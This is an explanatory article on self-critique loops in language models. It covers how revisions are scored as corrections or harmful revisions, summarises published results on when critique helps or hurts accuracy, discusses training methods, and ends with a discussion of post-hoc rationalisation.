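# Training language models to correct their answers instead of defending them in self-critique

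## Self-critique loops and the four outcomes of a revision

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions in ordinary language. Some of its answers are wrong. One inexpensive remedy is to ask the same model to criticise its answer and then answer again. This procedure, called the self-critique loop, needs no human reader, and developers use it both to improve answers before users see them and to produce training material for later models. It helps only when the critique leads to a better answer. If the critique instead adds new reasons to believe the original mistake, the user is worse off than before. Since 2022, researchers have been trying to measure how often each outcome occurs and to train models to correct their mistakes after a critique.

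### One pass through the loop

A model asked which city the Australian parliament met in during 1920 might answer Canberra. The right answer is Melbourne, because parliament didn't move to Canberra until 1927. A second prompt contains the question and the model's answer, with an instruction to report any mistakes. In a good critique, the model would point out that Canberra was still under construction in 1920 and that parliament had not yet moved. A third prompt contains the question, the first answer and the critique, with an instruction to give a final answer. The model's response, "Melbourne", is the revision. The loop can stop there, or the revision can go through another round. Some procedures skip the critique and just prompt the model for a better answer.

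The model had no outside help in this example. It had already learned the date of the move, but the original prompt failed to bring it out. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, called this setting intrinsic self-correction, where the same model revises its answer without a tool, search result, answer key or human comment. They also raised the obvious objection that a model able to find the right answer should have given it the first time.

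Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had already replied that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding one. This is convincing for some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that are hard to solve but simple to check. At most 2.1% of the puzzles went from right to wrong at the revision, compared with up to 13.25% of the questions in two test sets that are harder to check. But checking a bare fact is no easier than recalling it. To see that Canberra is wrong, the model needs the same knowledge that would have produced Melbourne. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that internal feedback cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

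Outside feedback can help a model correct its answers. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list the usual sources of this feedback: programs that run the model's code, search engines, human comments, stronger models and answer keys. They also warn against unfair comparisons. If the model can use a search engine for the revision but not for the first answer, an improvement may show only that searching is useful.

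Answer keys have caused the most confusion, because several early experiments used them to decide when to stop the loop, so right answers were never revised. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Accuracy could not have fallen, because the model retried only its wrong answers. Anyone who has the key does not need the model's answer, so this kind of result is not evidence that a model can correct itself.

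### Where the loop came from

Early work addressed the concern that human reviewers miss flaws in long texts. In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human-written critiques of summaries. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries, but the small ones did not benefit. On some tasks, including summarization, the models were better at recognizing a poor answer than at describing its flaws.

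Anthropic used the loop to produce training data in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. In the paper's example, the model first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises that answer because the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and its rewritten answer advises against it. The team then trained a model on the rewritten answers. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful, so a revision can improve for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the critique.

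In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested self-critique without any training. The same model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its score on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. They attributed the small gain in mathematics to the model's inability to tell whether its work contained an error. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was that everything looked good.

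### Four outcomes and how to count them

Where a question has a known right answer, a scorer can mark the first answer and the revision separately. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Revision right | Revision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | Kept correct answer | Harmful revision |
| **First answer wrong** | Correction | Retained error |

In the parliament example, changing Canberra to Melbourne is a correction, and changing Melbourne to Canberra is a harmful revision. Keeping Canberra or changing it to Sydney is a retained error.

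Five measures summarise the table. Accuracy at the first attempt is the share of all questions that the model gets right before the critique, and accuracy at the second attempt is the share it gets right afterwards. The net change is the second accuracy minus the first. The two flip rates are the share of all questions that go from wrong to right and the share that go from right to wrong. Answers that stay right or stay wrong don't affect the net change, so it equals the wrong-to-right rate minus the right-to-wrong rate. These definitions follow *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which used them to test a training method named SCoRe.

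Suppose a model first answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and we compare two systems for revising its answers. One changes nothing, while the other fixes 15 wrong answers and makes 15 right ones wrong.

| | Changes nothing | Fixes 15, spoils 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept correct answers | 60 | 45 |
| Harmful revisions | 0 | 15 |
| Corrections | 0 | 15 |
| Retained errors | 40 | 25 |
| Right after revision | 60 | 60 |

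Both systems finish at 60% with a net change of zero, but the idle system only wastes computing time. The busy one can repair errors, and it would be valuable if something could stop it from changing correct answers.

Real models come close to both cases. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, tested models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Deepseek-7B-Chat's accuracy went from 57.8% to 57.6%, and it kept 98.8% of its right answers and fixed 1.2% of its wrong ones. Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy also barely changed, from 76.3% to 76.4%, but it kept only about 85% of its right answers and fixed 49% of its wrong ones.

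A complete absence of flips doesn't necessarily show that a model is confident in its answers. In a test in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), OLMo-3-7B solved 533 of 1,319 school mathematics problems before revision and the same 533 after it. The procedure asked the model whether to keep or change each answer. The model explicitly chose to keep 869 answers, and the procedure kept another 432 by default. So for about a third of the problems, the stability came from a rule in the test software and is little evidence of the model's confidence.

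### Out of all questions, or out of the wrong ones

A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. In the example, the 15 corrections and the 15 harmful revisions are each 15% of all questions, but the corrections are 37.5% of the 40 wrong first answers and the harmful revisions are 25% of the 60 right ones. Zhang calls the share of wrong first answers that are corrected the recovery rate, and the share of right first answers that become wrong the harm rate.

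Correction and spoiling rates can look nearly equal as shares of all questions but differ widely as shares of the first answers that were wrong or right. On multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected its answers to 12.75% of all questions and spoiled 13.25%. Only 35% of its first answers were right, so it spoiled about 38% of its right answers and corrected about 20% of its wrong ones.

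Correction rates measured over wrong answers also have a weakness, because a strong model gives few wrong answers to count. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. It attributes the difference to stronger models making "deeper" errors. That may be right, but each model answered 500 questions, so the DeepSeek figure rests on about 30 errors and five corrections. Two or three more corrections would have closed most of the gap.

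The conditional rates are still the better guide to what a revision procedure will do elsewhere, because they separate its behaviour from the model's starting accuracy. Write *a* for accuracy at the first attempt, *R* for the recovery rate and *H* for the harm rate. Then:

net change = (1 − *a*) × *R* − *a* × *H*

For the busy system this is 0.40 × 0.375 − 0.60 × 0.25, which is zero. If the same system, with the same two rates, revised the answers of a model that starts at 90% accuracy, it would fix 3.75 answers in every hundred and spoil 22.5, a loss of almost 19 points. Revision breaks even when *a* equals *R* / (*R* + *H*), which is 60% here. The more accurate the first answers are, the lower the harm rate has to be for revision to improve accuracy.

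A developer also can't easily set the two rates independently. Yang and colleagues tried different revision prompts on Llama3-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over three test sets. Asking the question again preserved 90.9% of right answers and repaired 29.3% of wrong ones. A prompt urging confidence preserved 96.2% but repaired 14.6%, while a prompt urging criticism preserved 67.8% and repaired 48.7%. Changing the wording mostly made the model more or less likely to change its answers, with little sign that it got better at identifying which ones needed changing.

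### What the retained errors have in common

In a retained error, the answers before and after revision are both wrong, which can happen in several ways. The critique may have missed the error, or identified it without leading to a repair. The model may also have replaced one wrong answer with another, which Huang and colleagues count separately. Yang and colleagues label all retained errors "stubborn", which is too strong for a model that changed its answer, for example from Canberra to Sydney.

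Some of them are post-hoc rationalisations. A model produces these arguments to support an answer it has already given, and it would have produced them whether or not that answer was right. For instance, a model might write that Canberra was founded in 1913 as the purpose-built capital, so parliament must have been sitting there by 1920.

Because both answers are "Canberra", the scorer records a retained error, just as it would if the critique were only "no mistakes found". Accuracy figures and flip rates are therefore the same in both cases. The cases differ much more for the user, since the argument about 1913 starts from a true date and makes the wrong answer more persuasive.

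### How training can change a revision

Unlike prompting, supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself, by continuing its training on a fixed set of worked examples. This training raises the probability the model gives to each successive word of the example text. To teach revision, a developer can collect questions with wrong first answers and good revisions, and train the model to reproduce the revisions. Yang and colleagues also included right first answers, so that the model would learn to leave those unchanged. The examples stay the same as the model changes, and the mistakes in them may differ from those it later makes.

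In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the reward can come from a program that compares the final number with an answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. No such program exists for qualities like helpfulness, so developers train a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which answers people prefer, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward whether it came from a sound critique or a lucky guess.

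Training hard on an imperfect reward can damage a model, so developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 10* of his course on training methods, Lambert gives the standard form as the reward minus a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Developers estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the model in training and averaging the logarithm of each answer's probability under that model divided by its probability under the reference. If an answer has become ten times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.05 the penalty is about 0.12, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. A large β therefore also helps preserve old habits, including a habit of never changing an answer. Lambert notes that several 2026 training recipes, including those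 for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit this penalty.

Simple programs can't mark the answers to many questions, so researchers use another language model as judge. A prompt printed in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) gives the judge a question, a reference answer and the answer under test, and tells it to reply yes or no. The judge mostly has to compare two texts. Judging is harder without a reference answer, because the judge must rely on its own knowledge or taste. Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 without reference answers to choose between original and refined texts, and reported correlations with human preferences of 68% to 82%, depending on the task. If such a judge shares the model's mistaken belief about Canberra, it will mark the wrong answer as right, and a reward based on its verdict will train the model to keep that answer.

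## Cases in which self-critique made answers worse

The best-known evidence against self-critique comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice commonsense questions. The model had appeared to improve when an answer key was used to stop it from revising correct answers. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep each answer, and its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of critique. After a second round, accuracy was 41.8%.

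### The 2023 experiments

They tested four models on the commonsense questions and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Commonsense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Commonsense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
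| GPT-4-Turbo | Mathematics | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Commonsense | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | Mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | Commonsense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every score was lower at the end than at the start. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, but the other models answered a random 200 questions from each, so each question counts for half a point. GPT-4-Turbo ended with two fewer correct answers on the commonsense questions, which may be due to chance. The drops for GPT-3.5 on the commonsense questions and for Llama-2 on both tests are far too large to be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues later measured an 11.2-point drop for Gemini 1.5 Flash before they trained it to revise.

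Some of the damage probably came from the wording of the critique prompts. GPT-3.5's prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which suggests that there are some. In a multiple-choice question the wrong options often look relevant too, so a model has a plausible alternative to switch to. But milder wording didn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 three different critique prompts, including one that allowed for the answer being correct, and neither model got back to its starting accuracy with any of them. The prompt that reduced Llama-2's mathematics score least lowered it from 62% to 58% after one round, but the same prompt caused the model's largest drop on the commonsense questions, from 64% to 24%.

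Early reports that self-critique improved answers had weaknesses besides their use of an answer key. In one of Madaan and colleagues' tests, the model had to write a text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the critique prompt made that requirement clear. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, self-critique raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first answers covered 81.8%, and self-critique lowered that to 75.1%.

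One round of self-critique takes three calls to the model. With the same number of calls, the model can instead answer the question three times and keep the most common answer. Voting this way raised the mathematics score of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%.

### Harmful revisions behind a gain

Self-critique can raise overall accuracy and still make some answers worse. Zhang counted corrections and harmful revisions separately for 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. GSM8K contains math problems, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, and Corr2Cause asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

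| Model | Test | Corrections | Harmful revisions | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 301 | 50 | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |

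Self-critique corrected the same share of errors in both Llama models, but it raised the small model's accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the large model's by 1.1. The small model started at 17.4% accuracy and the large one at 89.3%. Self-critique made 19% of the small model's right answers wrong, but there were so few of them that the corrections outweighed the losses. The large model had many more right answers and fewer errors to correct, so its accuracy fell even though only 5% of its right answers became wrong.

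The 17.4% figure is suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the slightly older Llama3-8B on the same test. A limit on answer length or trouble reading the answers may have lowered the first score, in which case some of the 381 corrections fixed the output rather than the reasoning. Formatting problems can also exaggerate a loss. Devstral-2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, which is much worse than guessing. Zhang scored revisions without a readable answer as wrong, so missing answers may explain much of that fall.

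On the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, all five models that Stav and colleagues tested improved by between 1.2 and 7 points, but four of them lost more than half of the answers they had first got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It corrected wrong answers on 11% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, so it lost more than three-quarters of its original right answers. The other three were Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Many of these first answers were probably guesses, which the second attempt replaced with new guesses.

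Frequent changes aren't always harmful. Stav and colleagues also tested models on a version of the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that should point to three target words and away from three decoys. When revising, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues, but its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

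The effect of self-critique also depends on the method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on about 100 questions from each of seven test sets. In one method, Reflexion, a model writes a reflection on its attempt and tries again. Without outside tools, Reflexion lowered the models' average score on GSM8K from 86.5% to 67.6%. With tools, the average was 89.9%. The drop means that either right answers turned wrong or Reflexion's first attempts were already worse than the baseline. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models without tools got stuck on wrong answers, but that can't explain the drop, because an answer that stays wrong doesn't lower the score.

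When self-critique corrects some answers and spoils others, it may help to choose in advance which ones to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this using features of the first answer, such as the probabilities the model gave to its words. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. The approach failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, where revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7% but using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm in every case that the tuning and test questions were separate.

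### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Yang and colleagues describe revision with two probabilities. The confidence level, CL, is the probability that a right first answer stays right, which is one minus the harm rate. The critique score, CS, is the recovery rate. They estimated both for 11 models on six test sets. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities that open models gave to each option. Elsewhere, they sampled each model's answers several times. CL was usually high and CS low, but a high CS did not guarantee improvement. On commonsense questions, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 52.9% of its errors but kept only 81.7% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.4%. It was less likely to be right when reviewing a correct answer than when answering a question for the first time.

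Ideally, a critique would make a model more likely to change its wrong answers and no more likely to change its right ones. BoolQ is a convenient place to look for this, because a model that changes a yes-or-no answer can only move to the opposite one. If it switched at random, it would switch right and wrong answers equally often. The gap between the two switching rates therefore measures how well the model tells its right answers from its wrong ones. Yang and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B give these rates:

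| Second prompt | Right answers switched | Wrong answers switched | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 14.0% | 29.8% | 15.8 |
| Suggests the answer is likely to be correct | 3.9% | 8.9% | 5.0 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" and requests a new answer | 45.4% | 62.3% | 16.9 |

Compared with repeating the question, asking "Are you sure?" more than doubled the share of wrong answers that the model changed and more than tripled the share of right answers it changed, but the gap between the two shares hardly moved. Since 62.3% of the first answers were right, these rates imply an accuracy of about 57.5% after revision, compared with 64.8% when the prompt repeated the question. Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. As more of them showed a model keeping a right answer, CL rose and CS fell.

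Zhang compared five self-critique prompts across 11 models on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch answers added more harmful revisions than corrections.

Training can widen the gap between a model's ability to keep right answers (CL) and its ability to correct wrong ones (CS). Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on BoolQ examples that each contained a question, a first answer and the right final answer. When every first answer was right, the model learned to keep almost all its answers, with a CL of 99.1% and a CS of 1.0%. When every first answer was wrong, it learned to change almost all of them, with a CL of 1.3% and a CS of 98.9%. Neither model had learned to judge its answers. Training on a mixture of both kinds of example produced a CL of 83.7% and a CS of 57.8%, and revision raised accuracy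 from 62.4% to 74.0%. For a model fine-tuned only on questions and right answers, revision raised accuracy from 63.6% to 63.8%.

The form of the answer also affects how often models change it. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* tested six models on the same questions in multiple-choice and free-text form, with up to five rounds of review. One set of questions asked what an ambiguous pronoun referred to, and the other covered facts that people often get wrong. In free text, the models made many corrections in the first round or two, and then harmful revisions became more common as the answers drifted. In multiple choice, the models rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong.

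Multiple choice doesn't always make answers stable, though. GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice commonsense questions. The wording of the critique prompt may matter more than the question format, since Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to look for problems, whereas the six models only had to "review your previous responses".

### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

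Several studies suggest that weaker models fix a larger share of their mistakes than stronger ones do. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found this when comparing GPT-3.5 with a more accurate DeepSeek model on harder GSM8K problems, and attributes it to the depth of the errors. Shallow errors are slips in arithmetic, which made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. Deep errors come from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it.

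The results of Claude 3 Haiku, the third model, count against this explanation. Misreadings and faulty logic made up 63% of its errors and only 38% of GPT-3.5's, yet Claude fixed a slightly larger share of its errors. The labels are also weak evidence, because each model classified its own errors, and Claude recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong. DeepSeek's percentages can't describe all 30 of its errors, because one of them is 44%, while 13 out of 30 is 43% and 14 out of 30 is 47%.

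Stav and colleagues' counts allow a wider test with newer models. The table gives the share of wrong first answers that each model corrected, with its accuracy before revision in brackets. BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Logic puzzles | BBEH, short answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% (35%) | 15% (17%) | 12% (28%) | 10% (10%) |
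| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% (61%) | 24% (38%) | 27% (42%) | 19% (17%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% (76%) | 14% (29%) | 20% (35%) | 12% (11%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% (79%) | 22% (35%) | 11% (39%) | 17% (14%) |
| Gemini Pro | 100% (97%) | 9% (81%) | 25% (84%) | 16% (34%) |

On the logic puzzles, the more accurate models tended to fix a larger share of their errors, although Gemini Pro had only seven to fix. The short-answer tasks were the only ones on which the strongest model did worst. Mistral Large, which had the lowest starting accuracy on all four tests, never fixed the largest share of its errors.

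Yang and colleagues found that larger or newer models did not always fix a larger share of their errors than smaller or older models in the same family. On GSM8K, the smaller or older model fixed a larger share in the Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families, while the larger model did slightly better in the Llama family. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the larger or newer model fixed a larger share in every family except Qwen. For example, GPT-3.5 fixed 20.5% of its MMLU errors and GPT-4 Turbo fixed 49.6%.

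A simpler explanation would fit these results about as well. A model gets some questions right on some attempts and wrong on others, and it can fix those errors just by trying again. On an easy test, a weak model has many such questions. A strong model already gets most of them right, so a larger share of its remaining errors are ones it would repeat. Mistakes in the answer key would add to that share, since no model could fix them. If this explanation is right, weaker models will look better at revision mainly on tests where strong models already get almost everything right, unless checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

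### Finding an error and fixing it

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* also separately measured whether models could detect, locate and fix errors. GPT-3.5 judged 81.5% of its wrong solutions to be wrong but fixed only 26.8% of them. Claude recognised 10.1% of its wrong solutions and fixed 29.1%. It could fix more than it recognised because the correction prompt asked it to check each step, and solving the problem again can produce the right answer even if the model never identifies the mistake. GPT-3.5's detection rate may overstate its ability to detect errors, because the experiment included only wrong solutions and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

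The experiment couldn't measure harmful revisions because it used the answer key to choose which solutions to revise. Huang and colleagues criticised experiments for this flaw. Up to three rounds of reflection reportedly fixed 67.9% of GPT-3.5's errors and 60.8% of Claude's.

When the models used their own guess at the error's location as a hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. The paper concludes that hints hurt all three models, but its table shows DeepSeek's corrections rising from five to eight. Accurate hints have worked better. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2024) found that models could repair faulty reasoning when told where the mistake was. It also found that a small classifier trained to locate mistakes did so better than a prompted large model. A hint that points to the wrong step may be worse than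 no hint because it directs the model's attention to correct work.

Models may be especially poor at finding faults in their own work. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B correctly judged flawed reasoning 17.3% of the time when it was its own and 44.1% when it was another model's. The two sets contained different mistakes, so some of the difference may be because QwQ's own mistakes were harder to spot.

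A model can detect an error without correcting it. *AhaPro* (2026) points out that a model which notices a conflict in its reasoning can still fail to think of a better answer, or can think of one and not adopt it. Something similar can happen even when a tool does the checking. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models could test whether the web links they cited worked. GPT-5-nano ran the test but repeatedly proposed links that had failed it. Forty-eight invented links persisted through as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1 under the same procedure.

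### Tasks on which self-critique helped

The clearest gains were on Stav and colleagues' logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, and the model must find values that satisfy all of them. To check a solution, a model only has to go through the conditions one at a time, which the revision prompt told the models to do. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large and from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude corrected its answers on 17.9% of the puzzles and changed no correct answer to a wrong one.

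BBEH contains 23 kinds of task, and the average gain from revision varied widely between them. Revision raised accuracy by 16.2 points on puzzles about who lives in which house, 13.4 on working out who is lying and 12.7 on calculations with dates and times. It lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on recommending films, 3.4 on recognising sarcasm and 2.5 on questions about sport. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate each task for how much reasoning it needed and how easy its answers were to verify. Tasks with higher ratings on either measure tended to gain more, with rank correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of verification. One exception was identifying geometric shapes, which was rated 90 out of 100 for reasoning but lost 2.1 points of accuracy after revision.

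The BBEH gains may overstate the value of critique, because the first prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format while the revision prompt invited the model to think step by step. The model might have done just as well by writing out its reasoning on the first attempt. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt added no new facts or constraints, but this difference remained. Huang and colleagues found a similar flaw in the concept-writing test. On Humanity's Last Exam, where both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gain was statistically significant for two of the five models.

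Tie and colleagues' largest gain needs similar caution. Self-Refine raised the average score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, from 18.6% to 40.7%. Guessing would score about 25%, so something other than poor reasoning must have lowered the first score. On the harder problems of the MATH test, where the starting score was a more believable 75.1%, Self-Refine added 6.7 points.

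The successful tasks mostly give the model something definite to check, such as a condition, a count or a step in a calculation, whereas recommending a film or recalling a sporting fact does not. Huang and colleagues similarly note that a model can often detect when a reply is inappropriate in tone or unsafe, even though it struggles to find errors in its reasoning.

### Reasoning models and newer models

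The large drops reported in 2023 came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have replaced. The separate measurements of detecting, locating and fixing errors also used only older models (GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a DeepSeek chat model). Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest model in the comparison of free text with multiple choice was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stav and colleagues tested more recent models, as did Zhang, but neither study covered the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

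Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer and often check their work as they go, so a separate critique may find fewer errors. Stav and colleagues' results for Gemini Pro are consistent with this. On the multiple-choice BBEH tasks, it changed 4.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong, and its gains on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam were all below 1.5 points. Tie and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting score on most tests.

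Zhang's results suggest that the type of question still matters for these models. In all five of the smaller models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, revision raised GSM8K scores, by 1.6 to 6.5 points, and lowered BoolQ scores, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. Phi-4-reasoning lost 9.5 points on BoolQ. A related model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, made 27 corrections and 31 harmful revisions on GSM8K, but it might have done better with a higher length limit, because the limit cut off its reasoning in about half of the first answers and more than 40% of the revisions.

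Self-critique can also make a model's statements about its own certainty less reliable. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to review both their answers and how sure they were, for up to five rounds. Accuracy did not notably improve, and on factual questions the average gap between the models' stated certainty and their accuracy grew. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B's gap grew from 22 to 27 percentage points, while its accuracy fell from 69.7% to 68.2%. A reasoning model of the same size, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had a gap of 33 points both before and after.

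## What it means to rationalise an earlier answer

A model can stand by a wrong answer because it checked the answer and missed the mistake, or because it would have defended anything it had written. Accuracy scores are the same either way, so developers need a definition that separates the two cases if they want to discourage automatic defence without punishing honest mistakes.

### Support that doesn't depend on the truth

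A critique is a post-hoc rationalisation if the model would have supported its answer even if the answer were wrong. Any model that misses a mistake has supported a wrong answer, so a single case isn't enough to show rationalisation. The test also has to cover other answers the model might have given. Suppose a model wrongly says that the Australian parliament met in Canberra in 1920, and defends it. It is rationalising if it would have defended Sydney just as readily after giving that answer. If it would have rejected Sydney, its critique depends at least partly on information the model has about the question.

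Over many questions, the definition becomes a comparison of two rates. Let *r* be the share of right answers that the model's critiques endorse, and *w* the share of wrong ones. Then:

odds that an endorsed answer is right = odds before the critique × *r* / *w*

In pure rationalisation, *r* equals *w*, so an endorsement gives no information about whether the answer is right. If 60 of 100 first answers are right and the model endorses 95% of both right and wrong answers, an endorsed answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it endorses 95% of the right answers but only 38% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to 79%. Real models fall in between. When the prompt repeated the question, Llama3-8B's switching rates on BoolQ imply that an answer it kept was right about 67% of the time, compared with 62% for all first answers.

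Eliezer Yudkowsky described the extreme case in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two boxes contains a diamond, and the owners bid to hire someone who will argue that it is in their box. The owner of box B wins, so the arguer writes down that the diamond is in B and only then lists the signs that favour B. The signs may all be real, but the conclusion is evidence only of which owner bid more. Models rarely reach this extreme, because some wrong answers are hard to defend. A model that tries to justify an arithmetic mistake may run into a step that doesn't work. If it wrongly says that "parliament met in Canberra", nothing in the sentence would stop it from defending the claim.

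Philosophers use a narrower definition. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, require a distorting factor, which makes a person favour a conclusion without being good evidence for it. In their example, a newspaper seller hands Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She wants the money, so she justifies keeping it by deciding that he is a fool and that his papers are sometimes wet. Their list of distorting factors includes overcommitment to what one said yesterday, which is close to a model defending its first answer.

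Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests. If the justification were taken away, a rationaliser would stay about as confident and would find another argument or stop arguing. If the preference were taken away, the same person would not find the justification good enough. A researcher could adapt both tests to the Canberra case by telling the model that the city's founding in 1913 proves nothing, or by showing it the argument about 1913 without its earlier answer. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat the tests as signs of rationalisation and not as a strict definition, because a rationaliser can run out of plausible arguments or happen to find good ones. They do not count deliberate lies as rationalisation.

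Definitions in AI research more often concern the order of events. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls reasoning post-hoc when a model constructs the steps to justify a predetermined answer, and it treats gaps or irrelevant steps as a separate fault. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, look for a mismatch between a model's private reasoning and the explanation it then gives, such as an admitted guess followed by a confident derivation. This check catches flagrant cases but misses a model whose private reasoning contains the same bad argument. Order alone is not a fault, because a model that has learned that the answer is Melbourne can reasonably give it first and explain it afterwards.

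### Ignorance, honest error, persistence and pressure

A model may keep Canberra because it never learned when parliament moved. This is ignorance, and the model will change its answer once someone supplies the date. A model that learned a wrong date, say 1917, makes a sincere error when it checks Canberra against that date and approves it. Its critique still responds to evidence, though the evidence is false, because the same check would have led it to reject Canberra as the answer for 1910.

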